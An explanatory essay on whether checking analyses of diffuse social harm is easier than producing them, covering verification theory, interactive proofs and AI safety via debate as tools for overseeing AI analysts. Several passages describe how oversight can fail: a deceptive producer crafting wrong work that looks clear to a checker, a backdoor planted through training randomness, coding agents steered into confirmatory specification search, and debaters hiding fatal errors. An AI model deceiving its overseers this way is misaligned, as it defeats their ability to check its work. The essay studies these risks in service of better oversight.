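# Whether checking is easier than producing for analyses of diffuse social harm

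## What is an analysis of diffuse social harm, and what would it mean to check one?

A diffuse social harm affects many people, does small or uncertain damage to each, and leaves no single event or victim that would prove it. Air pollution is a familiar example. It slightly damages health across a whole city, but a doctor can seldom attribute one patient's illness to exhaust fumes. An analysis of diffuse social harm is research, usually statistical, meant to establish that such a harm has occurred, how large it is and what caused it. Artificial intelligence is a more recent suspected cause. For example, an AI product might make its users slightly lonelier or gradually less trusting of what they read online.

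Somebody has to check such an analysis before a regulator or a company acts on it. The generation-verification gap is the difference in effort between producing a good answer and checking one. Some researchers expect humans to be able to oversee AI systems that write these analyses, because checking work is usually easier than producing it. Whether checking is easier for diffuse harms depends on what an analysis contains and what counts as checking it.

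### Harm without an event or a victim

After a tanker spills oil, investigators have a date, a ship, a blackened coast and fishermen who can show what they lost. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) contrasts an oil leak with the harms that AI can do to society, which are harder to see, measure or predict. It gives several reasons why courts do not address such harms. People often do not notice the damage because they cannot see how the system works, and those who do notice struggle to show what caused it. Many would not sue because each person's loss is too small to justify the expense. The damage also tends to appear late and to build up from widespread or repeated use, often by many organisations at once, so no single occurrence explains it.

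Smuha also sorts harms by whose interest suffers. A collective harm is the sum of harms to individuals, while a societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, including people who never interacted with the system. The integrity of elections is one such interest. A diffuse harm can be either kind. A checker can in principle measure a collective harm by adding up the harms to individuals, but can't measure damage to an institution that way.

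Other writers on AI policy describe the same kind of problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives reduced trust in online sources as an example of a social harm that could be "complex and diffuse" and for which it may be hard to hold any one company liable. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, includes mental illness and misinformation among the widespread harms AI could cause. It has a separate category for harms from AI built by many scattered creators, where no one is uniquely accountable. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), Heidi Lund argues that European Union rules fit such effects poorly because they focus on individual harm, an identifiable incident and clear causality, none of which is present in the cumulative influence of lawful ranking and recommendation systems.

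The most ambitious example is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that as AI replaces human work and thought, humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. It proposes indicators to detect this loss. The economic ones include labour's and AI's separate shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, it suggests measuring how much widely consumed content humans still create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems have become. The political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether humans can still understand it, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still work.

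Some of these numbers would be easy to collect, but interpreting them would be harder. Labour's share of US GDP has a long baseline, having stayed near 60% for more than a century. But Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people. They also expect that strong growth could mask the change, because people might get richer in absolute terms while their say in economic decisions shrank. And they leave open how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. Two analysts could therefore agree on every indicator and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

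### The five parts of an analysis

In a smaller, invented example, a research team studies an AI companion app, a chatbot that people use for company, with 10 million users. The team finds that the app raised its users' loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another on a scale.) Loneliness rose by 0.25 standard deviations among 2 million users, a fifth of the total, and did not change among the other 8 million, which gives the average of 0.05. The team ends its analysis with the sentence "The product is harmful."

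No single user could confirm or refute this. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a person who started in the middle and rose by 0.25 standard deviations would go from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than about 60%. Moving house or having a bad month at work could cause a change that large.

The team's work has five parts, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the conclusion.

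**Framing** is the team's choice of question, outcome, population, comparison and period before it estimates anything. The team chose to measure loneliness rather than, say, sleep or time with friends, and to study users but not their families. It compared using the app with not using it, although many users might otherwise have turned to social media. It also had to decide whether to follow people for six weeks or three years.

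**Data and measurement** come next. The team can't measure loneliness directly, so it relies on a questionnaire, and the answers depend on the wording and on who replies. If the people the app hurt most deleted it before the second survey, they are missing from the data.

**The causal estimate** is the step from a pattern in the data to an effect of the app. It requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the app. Nobody can observe that, so the team uses a substitute, such as the change in loneliness among similar people who never installed the app. This substitution depends on an identification assumption, which lets the team treat a correlation as a causal effect but which the data in hand cannot fully test. Here the team must assume that loneliness would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the app had never existed. If people install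 companion apps when they are already becoming lonelier, that assumption fails, and the team blames the app for a trend that was already under way.

**Aggregation** means using weights to combine different effects on different people into one total or ranking. The average of 0.05 gives every user equal weight, which looks neutral but is a choice. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that adding up harms treats one person's unit of harm as identical to another's. It describes two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy's victims all belong to a particular group, such as poor African-Americans, while the other's are picked by chance. The totals match, but most people would judge the policies quite differently. Similarly, if all 10 million users of the companion app had become lonelier by 0.05, the average would have been the same, but readers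 might well have cared less.

**The verdict** is the conclusion drawn from the estimates, such as "The product is harmful." It depends on how much loneliness is too much and on what the 8 million unaffected users got out of the app, so a reader can accept every number in the study and still reject the verdict.

Researchers have studied some of these parts far more closely than others. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, asked at least five analysts to re-analyse the data behind each of 100 published studies. They list the main places where competent analysts diverge: ambiguous research questions, different ways of measuring a concept, data preparation, model choice and undiscovered errors. These all concern framing, data or the causal estimate. The analysts tested whether an effect existed and in which direction,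 so they didn't have to weigh one person's harm against another's or decide how much harm is too much.

### Four ways to check

"Checking" covers several activities, and a study can pass one and fail the next.

| Kind of check | What the checker does | For the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Runs the same analysis on the same data to see whether the same numbers come out | Runs the team's code on the team's survey file and looks for 0.05 |
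| Robustness re-analysis | Answers the same question from the same data with other defensible methods | Picks a different comparison group or statistical model |
| Replication | Tests the same claim on new data | Surveys a fresh sample of users and non-users |
| Rebuilding | Does the whole analysis again, including its choices of question, method and weights | Decides afresh whether loneliness was the right outcome, then carries on to a verdict |

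The first three rows simplify the five types of test in Dreber and Johannesson's *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (2023). One type lies between reproduction and robustness re-analysis, in which the checker tries to recreate a result from the published description, without the original code or without the exact dataset. The framework also divides replications into direct ones, which keep the original design, and conceptual ones, which test the same hypothesis with a different design or analysis. All five types take the original hypothesis as given. Rebuilding is the only one of the four checks that doesn't, so it is the only one that covers every part of the analysis, from the framing to the verdict.

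Reproduction is the narrowest kind of check. According to *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), a successful reproduction means that the authors reported their results precisely, not that the finding is correct. The data may still contain coding errors, something other than the suspected cause may explain the effect, or the authors may have run many analyses and published the favorable ones. If the companion-app team picked a bad comparison group, rerunning its code will still return 0.05.

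A checker also can't run only the easiest test and assume that the others would have given the same result. Miske's study was part of SCORE, a programme in which 865 collaborators evaluated 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that published a summary of the results, reproducibility, robustness and replicability were only modestly correlated with one another.

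### What "easier" can mean

Checking is easier than producing if it takes less of some resource, such as hours of human work, data, skill or computing. A check can take little of one resource and a lot of another. The American Economic Association (AEA) employs a Data Editor who tests whether authors' code yields their published results. The AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code* explains that the office sometimes passes a test to outsiders because they may have expertise, software, data access or computing power that the office lacks.

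The human hours needed for checking have fallen fastest, at least for reproduction. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two AI coding agents the data and code behind 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results without human help. Claude Code got 93.4% right and Codex 62.1%. The test was favourable, because they had kept only results that came out identically when they ran the code themselves, plus ten that the agents should have recognised as impossible to reproduce. Still, it suggests that reproduction from complete materials now takes very little human time.

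More thorough checks have taken much longer. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) reports that teams who reproduced published studies and then tried alternative methods worked an average of 13 active days, and about 8% of teams worked more than 100. The longest efforts typically involved major coding errors or other problems in the original study, followed by repeated correspondence with its authors.

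Agents can also do some of this harder work, but it takes computing power. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but not the original code. The best agent matched the direction of the published effect for 91% of the coefficients it produced. It also ran the longest, cost the most and made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents.

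Checking takes skill and background knowledge as well as time. One paper that Kohler and colleagues used did not specify which number in the dataset stood for the Democratic Party. One agent guessed 100, and another correctly guessed 200. Someone who knew the dataset would not have needed to guess, and an extra week of work would not have helped someone who didn't know it.

Data can be the hardest of the four to obtain. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in SCORE. Missing material also made checks less successful. Miske and colleagues could reproduce roughly nine papers in ten at least approximately when they had the authors' data and code, but fewer than four in ten when they had to reconstruct the dataset from its original sources and write new code. The best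 record of who used the companion app, and how much, would be on the company's servers. A regulator could not begin a check without that record, even with excellent statisticians and unlimited computing.

### Why overseers of AI need to know

So far humans have written most of the evidence about what AI does to society. If AI systems come to write it, their overseers in ministries, courts and AI companies will have to judge analyses that they lack the time or knowledge to produce. Smuha notes that even public bodies often lack the expertise to analyse environmental harm on their own, and she proposes a public agency to monitor AI's effects on society as the European Environment Agency monitors pollution. If checking an analysis takes as much work as writing one, such an agency could check only as many as it could have written and would have to take the rest on trust.

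Trusting an analysis would be a weak substitute for checking it. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle changes in the wording of a prompt could push coding agents into confirmatory specification search, trying out analytical choices until the results match expectations. Suppose the company behind the companion app asks an AI system for a study of loneliness and publishes the verdict "no meaningful harm". An overseer with the code and the data could have a machine recompute the average overnight. But the overseer may have to redo much of the original thinking to find out whether loneliness was the right thing to measure, or whether the 2 million users deserved more weight than the other 8 million.

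## Why would anyone expect checking to be easier?

The expectation comes partly from theoretical computer science, where researchers have long studied problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. The same pattern appears in daily life, where a diner who cannot cook can still tell that a soup is too salty.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

A standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that can each be true or false. This one has four variables:

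(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d) and (not a or not b or c)

The puzzle is whether some choice of values makes all four brackets true at once. A bracket is true if at least one of its three items is true. Suppose someone proposes that a and c are true and that b and d are false. A reader can confirm in a few seconds that this works, because a makes the first bracket true, c makes the second true, and "not b" makes the other two true.

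Someone without a proposed answer could try all 16 combinations. Each extra variable doubles the number, so 10 variables give 1,024 combinations and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a computer can check a proposed answer to a puzzle with 300 variables and 1,000 brackets by looking up at most 3,000 values.

Computer scientists place a yes-or-no problem in the class NP if a computer can verify a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This proof is called a certificate. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a list of values that solves the puzzle. Computer Things' *The Halting Problem is a terrible example of NP-Harder* (2025) points out that the definition requires nothing for "no" answers. Nobody knows a general way to supply a short certificate that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution.

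Claims about harm can similarly be easier to refute than to prove. If a company reports that its product has harmed no group of users, a critic can refute the claim by identifying one group that the product did harm, but the company would have to show that every group was unharmed to prove it.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose "yes" answers it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

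### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many researchers used to make a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, where c is a constant greater than zero that is the same for every method. Adding some fixed number of variables would then always double the work, whatever the method.

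In October 2026, AI systems proved the hypothesis false. OpenAI published its proof on October 26. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier without human input. Both companies also formalized their results in Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n) steps, ignoring a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the gap between solving 3-SAT and checking a solution is smaller than the hypothesis implied. The gap is still large because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n, and P versus NP remains open. The result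 also gives no faster way to solve some other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

In practice the gap has hardly changed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the brackets above). No computer could store a puzzle large enough for the algorithm to do anything cleverer.

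The refutation does weaken one common reason for believing that checking is easier than producing. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists two arguments for thinking that P and NP differ: many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for NP-complete problems, and a fast method for one of them would solve them all. Decades of failure had also made the Exponential Time Hypothesis look safe, so the failure to find an easy way to produce something is only moderate evidence that none exists.

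### The argument for overseeing AI

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, applied the idea well beyond formal puzzles in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Leike hoped that AI systems would eventually do most of this research while humans evaluated the results, and he gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism. In his examples, football crowds can tell who is winning although few could play at that level, shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it.

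Leike claimed that checking is also easier than producing in academic research, citing the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12 hours (four reviews of three hours each). When NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers, they still agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on about 63% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, and Leike limited the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. A reviewer who spends three hours on a paper seldom reruns the analysis, and doing so took the teams in Brodeur's study 13 days on average.

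Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. The same argument could apply to research on social harm, where one good study of air pollution can persuade governments that could not have carried it out. But a bad study can persuade them too, so persuasion alone doesn't show that they checked the study.

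Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, has argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea that they would never have had. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains existing observations far more easily than they could have invented the theory. Testing a computer chip is easier than designing and manufacturing one. Outside research, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

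Most of these examples can be tested in the real world. Christiano says that software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use it and get clear explanations and good tests from the programmer. He adds that judging a machine-learning paper can take more data than the paper contains, such as an independent replication. Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation would be without feedback from the real world. He writes that if a program might be dangerous to run, the checker could find it easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find a flaw hidden in it.

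People get very little feedback of this kind about diffuse harms. A phone buyer notices when the battery dies at noon, but a user of the companion app has no such moment. Leike's closest example is nutritional supplements, where he thinks evaluation fails. Buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out what is in them, and low-quality products often flood the market.

Leike has also expressed doubt about a subject close to social harm. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he said he didn't know whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policy is good. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he was more optimistic about alignment overall but reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although his team at Anthropic had focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. An analysis of diffuse harm looks like such a task, at least in its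 framing and verdict.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that using P versus NP to argue that checking is easier than producing is close to circular, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If P and NP differ, then some of these problems are hard to solve, but that doesn't show that other problems are easier to check than to solve.

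He gives an example in which checking is harder than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that finishes, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever.

Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to accept every case a producer offers. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If somebody delivers a pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall, confirming that it exceeds six inches would take very precise instruments and perhaps a philosophical account of what "tall" means. But the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a checker who receives a baffling program can ask for one that obviously finishes. The producer could also supply a certificate, such as the number of steps after which the program stops, and the checker could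 run it for that long.

An overseer could apply this rule to analyses of harm by rejecting any that are too tangled to follow. But some questions have no clear-cut answer, so rejecting an analysis won't produce one. A company can rewrite a confusing program, but it can't enlarge a 0.05 effect to make it easier for a regulator to see. If the true effect is small on average and depends on the comparison group, an honest analyst can only report a borderline result, and demanding clear results would favour analysts who hide the uncertainty.

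Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, defended the principle differently. If some method can find the answer to a problem, a checker can ignore the producer's argument, run the method and see whether the answer is the same. Checking is therefore never harder than producing, as long as the checker is free to choose how to check. This is correct, but checking this way means rebuilding the answer, so it helps only a checker who has the producer's skill, data and computing power.

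Wentworth replied to Christiano that sending back unclear cases works if the remaining errors are accidental, but that a producer who wants to deceive can search for a case that looks clear to the checker and is wrong. More capable producers are better at this search. Leike had conceded a similar point in 2022, noting that someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and that an evaluator who didn't know about this trick would miss it in the code.

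Careful readers can miss a flaw for a long time, even when no one is trying to deceive them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

Christiano thinks such flaws are much easier to recognise once somebody points them out. He looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could understand the tricks fairly quickly after seeing an explanation. It is hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. AI systems could therefore help human overseers by finding flaws, an idea researchers have developed into debates between AI systems in front of a weaker judge. Wentworth was not reassured by the shortage of known counterexamples, since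 people would not notice a deception that worked.

Each side is right about a different claim. A checker with the company's records could settle in an afternoon whether the team left out users who deleted the app. It is harder to confirm that the team left out nothing that matters, because that claim covers everything the team might have done. An overseer who has confirmed and corrected ten specific flaws has a better analysis, but still doesn't know whether others remain.

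### Easier is not the same as easy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano's view rests on an intuition that verifying solutions is generally "easy". A researcher who shares Christiano's view objected that this is different from claiming that checking is easier than producing. A refrigerator may have defects its buyer will never discover, but buying it still makes sense unless the buyer could more easily have built a better one.

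For a refrigerator, it is enough that checking is easier than producing. An overseer also needs checking to fit within a budget. Suppose a thorough analysis of a product takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 to check. An agency with 2,000 staff hours a year can check 20 analyses, so if companies submit 500, it will have to take 480 on trust, even though checking is ten times easier. Checking must also be good enough for the decision that depends on it. A reviewer who catches half of all serious errors in a tenth of the time it took to produce the work is useful to a journal, but a ministry deciding whether to ban a product may need to catch nearly all of them.

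AI changes the comparison by making production easier. Fortnow recalls in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves. Understanding the results has not become easier as quickly. Xu Yue (2026) reports in China Science Daily that Impagliazzo called the first version of the refutation OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, and that a working group plans to write a proof that humans can fully follow, with review meetings continuing into 2027. When a machine finds a result without human input, as Anthropic's did, nearly all the human work is checking and explaining.

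### Judging an outcome and judging its cause

One participant in these online debates applied the principle directly to society. He argued that people are much better at judging whether a social outcome is good than at bringing a good one about, and cited as evidence that far more people do the judging. On this view, social reformers are wrong to assume that because they can easily see what is wrong, they can just as easily create better norms.

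Many people are critics, but that doesn't show that they judge well. Still, checking is plausibly easier than producing when people can see the outcome. Most people would recognise a lonelier city as a worse one, but few would know how to make it less lonely.

Another participant replied that the important task is to verify in advance that an action will have good consequences. He gave the example of an AI system that outputs a million lines of code, along with a claim that running them will produce a cure for cancer and do nothing bad. Everybody can recognise a cure once it exists, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to run the code. He also said that claims about the net effect of a proposed California law on AI safety are very hard to verify.

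Judging after the event is not much easier when the question is what caused the outcome. Suppose that the share of a city's residents who say they often feel lonely rises from 30% to 33% in two years. One analyst blames companion apps, another blames rising rents that forced people to move away from their friends, and a third thinks that residents have become more willing to admit to loneliness. They all agree that loneliness is bad, but that doesn't help them choose between the explanations. To choose, they would have to estimate what the share would have been without each suspected cause, and nobody can observe that share to check the estimate.

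When a harm is diffuse, people may not even be able to judge the outcome without an analysis. Residents cannot notice a rise of three percentage points on their own. They learn about it from a survey, so they have to trust the survey before they can object to the rise.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

The examples on both sides of this debate fit a distinction that *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) draws for university mathematics. Some checks are bounded, meaning that they have a known end, which the checker reaches after a fixed set of steps. For example, a student who could not have solved an equation can substitute the proposed solution back into it and see whether the two sides match. Confirming that a probability lies between 0 and 1 is also a bounded check. The end can be far away, as when a program stops only after a trillion steps, but the checker knows what reaching it would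 mean.

Other checks are unbounded. Osano's example is deciding whether a population's growth is better described by an exponential curve, which keeps getting steeper, or a logistic curve, which levels off. The choice can't be checked by substituting it into an equation. Osano argues that the checker needs nearly as much skill as the person who did the original work, and often more, because it is easier to avoid a believable mistake than to spot one. People without that skill tend to rely on appearances. Osano cites Selden and Selden (2003), who found that undergraduates could be poor at judging whether a purported proof was valid and might go by its format and symbols instead of its logic.

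A good certificate can limit how much work checking takes. A student trying to decide whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible may have no clear point at which to stop. Once somebody has written the proof in Lean, a computer can check each step mechanically. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses what people wanted to know. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and concluded that the Lean statement was correct, although its bound is weaker than the one in the paper.

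In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to be much smarter at tasks whose results are easy to verify. If so, an AI system analyzing social harm could be excellent at the statistics but much less reliable at choosing the question, and easy checks would help the overseer least where the system was weakest.

Checking the companion-app study involves both kinds of work. A checker can confirm the average in seconds from the figures for the two groups of users. Rerunning the team's code also has a known end, but deciding whether loneliness was the right outcome to measure does not. The checker might think of sleep, then time spent with friends, then effects on the users' families, and could not rely on a list drawn up in advance to know when they had considered enough outcomes.

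## Can a weaker judge check a stronger analyst by questioning it?

A certificate is a fixed document that the checker reads alone. A checker who can also ask randomly chosen questions can test some claims that have no known short certificate.

Suppose a man says he can tell two brands of cola apart, and his friend cannot taste any difference. She tosses a coin to choose a brand, pours it out of his sight and asks him to taste it and name the brand. If he were guessing, he would be right half the time, and would get all 20 of 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that he can tell the colas apart, although they still taste the same to her.

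Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A prover with large resources makes a claim, and a verifier with limited resources questions the prover, then accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier should nearly always accept a true claim from an honest prover (completeness) and almost never accept a false one, however clever the prover is (soundness).

### Checking a sum without adding it up

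Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check an enormous sum with very little calculation. It also works on a tiny sum. Take the function

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. The prover claims that the total is 11, and the verifier wants to check this without adding the four values. Both of them work modulo 101, which means that they divide any larger result by 101 and keep the remainder.

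1. The prover adds up the two cases for y, leaves x open and sends the formula 2 + 7x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 9, and sees that they add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. The formula gives 37, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends a formula for g(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 11 and 26, and sees that they add up to 37.
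4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 8. The formula gives 131, or 30 after dividing by 101. The verifier works out g(5, 8) from the original definition, also gets 30, and accepts.

If the prover lies and claims that the total is 12, the true formula would fail the first test, so the prover sends a false one, such as 3 + 6x. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most one value of x, which here is 1. At x = 5 the false formula gives 33 instead of 37, and the prover has to defend a second false sum. The formula 10 + 13y would pass the test in step 3, but at y = 8 it gives 13, while the verifier's own calculation gives 30. The prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick an x or y at which the false and true formulas agree, which has a probability of at most 2 in 101. A much larger prime than 101 makes this risk negligible.

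The verifier saves no work with two variables, but with 30 the sum has more than a billion terms, and the verifier reads only 30 short formulas and calculates g once. A prover can use the protocol to show that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution, by proving that the sum that counts its solutions is zero.

The verifier needs a complete definition of g and must be able to calculate it at one point, even one like (5, 8) that was not in the original sum. A regulator could use the protocol to check a huge calculation on a data file. But nobody can write down a function that gives the harm to each of the companion app's 10 million users, because that harm depends on how lonely each user would have been without the app.

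### When the verifier is a person

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out conditions under which a person can question a large language model (LLM) and get the guarantees of an interactive proof. The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must not change during the review. Each check that counts as evidence must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. Because people, unlike computer verifiers, make mistakes when carrying out checks, there must also be a known limit on how often the person gets a check wrong.

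If these conditions hold, the person keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each passed check, the person divides the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim and ends the review. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 20, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions. Asking for an explanation can help the person decide what to check next, but it doesn't change the score.

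The main example is a conference timetable that an LLM says has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker, and checks requirements at random against the records. If one clash is hidden among 1,000 requirements, the organiser needs almost 3,000 random checks to reach a score of 20, even without making any mistakes, so reading the whole list once would be quicker.

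Random checks work much better on the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Freivalds' test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, and a wrong product fails at least half the time, wherever the error is. A wrong product therefore has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a person doing the whole multiplication by hand. Under their assumptions about human error, the five small checks would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full calculation, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation.

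Sumcheck and Freivalds' test are efficient because a single error anywhere makes a large share of the random tests fail. Errors in social research don't spread like this. A badly chosen comparison group can ruin the companion-app study, yet a checker who samples sentences from the report may find every one accurate.

Zhang and colleagues simulated their scheme by having one LLM question another. The answers that stayed unchanged under questioning were more accurate than the rest for some models and tasks but not for others. They have not tested the scheme on people.

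### Letting an opponent choose the question

When random questions are unlikely to hit the flaw, a checker can get help from someone who knows where it is. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

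One of their examples resembles sumcheck, except that an opponent, rather than random numbers, determines what gets checked next. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some huge number. She also says how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half and gives counts for its two parts, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. Each round halves the range, so a range of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

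Irving and colleagues also proved that a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge sees only an answer and a supporting argument from one side, the judge can settle questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is far smaller than PSPACE.

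Perfect debaters might need impossible amounts of computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). But the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form a human could judge, instead of expanding only the part in dispute.

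### A debate about the companion app

Suppose Alice defends the companion-app study and Bob attacks it before an official who has no time to redo the analysis. Alice says the app made its users lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations on average and is harmful. She divides her case into four claims: the average is correct, the survey asked both groups the same thing, the app caused the difference, and such a difference makes the product harmful. The debate's usefulness depends on which claim Bob disputes.

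If Bob disputes the average, Alice breaks it down into a rise of 0.25 among 2 million users and no change among 8 million. Bob accepts both figures but says they give an average of 0.025. They now disagree about arithmetic. The official multiplies 2 million by 0.25, divides by 10 million, gets 0.05 and rules for Alice without opening the data file.

Bob might say instead that the survey asked users about the past week and non-users about the past year. If Alice denies it, the dispute is about a **quotation**, and the official can settle it by reading one line of each questionnaire, provided the copies are genuine. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to reveal small pieces of a source too long for the judge to read, but they warn that this works only if the debaters cannot falsify those pieces.

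A dispute about the study's **causal assumption** is harder to settle. Bob says that users were already becoming lonelier before they installed the app. Alice produces earlier surveys in which loneliness changed at the same rate in both groups. Bob replies that many people installed the app just after a breakup, which would have made them lonelier from that month on. No document contains the answer. Irving and colleagues compare this to a debate about a coin toss in which nobody reveals the coin. The official knows more than before the debate, but can only judge who sounds more plausible.

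An honest debater's best answer might be that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it, but they point out that debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won.

Finally, Bob could accept every number and make the **value judgment** that the pleasure 8 million people got from the app outweighs the extra loneliness of the other 2 million. The debate can show the official considerations on both sides, but another official with different priorities could hear the same debate and reach the opposite verdict. Irving and colleagues accept that someone might trust debate to tell a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start with a mistaken moral view and refuse to give it up.

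The rules of debate also suit some arguments better than others. A debater can win by refuting any one of the opponent's points, which makes sense for a mathematical proof, where one wrong step invalidates the proof. But evidence of a diffuse harm may combine ten weak studies, and refuting one of them leaves most of the evidence intact. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence.

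### Flaws that nobody can locate

In all these examples, Bob knows which claim to attack. Beth Barnes and her colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges and found a problem they could not fix, which they described in a 2020 post (BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update* is an audio version). A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

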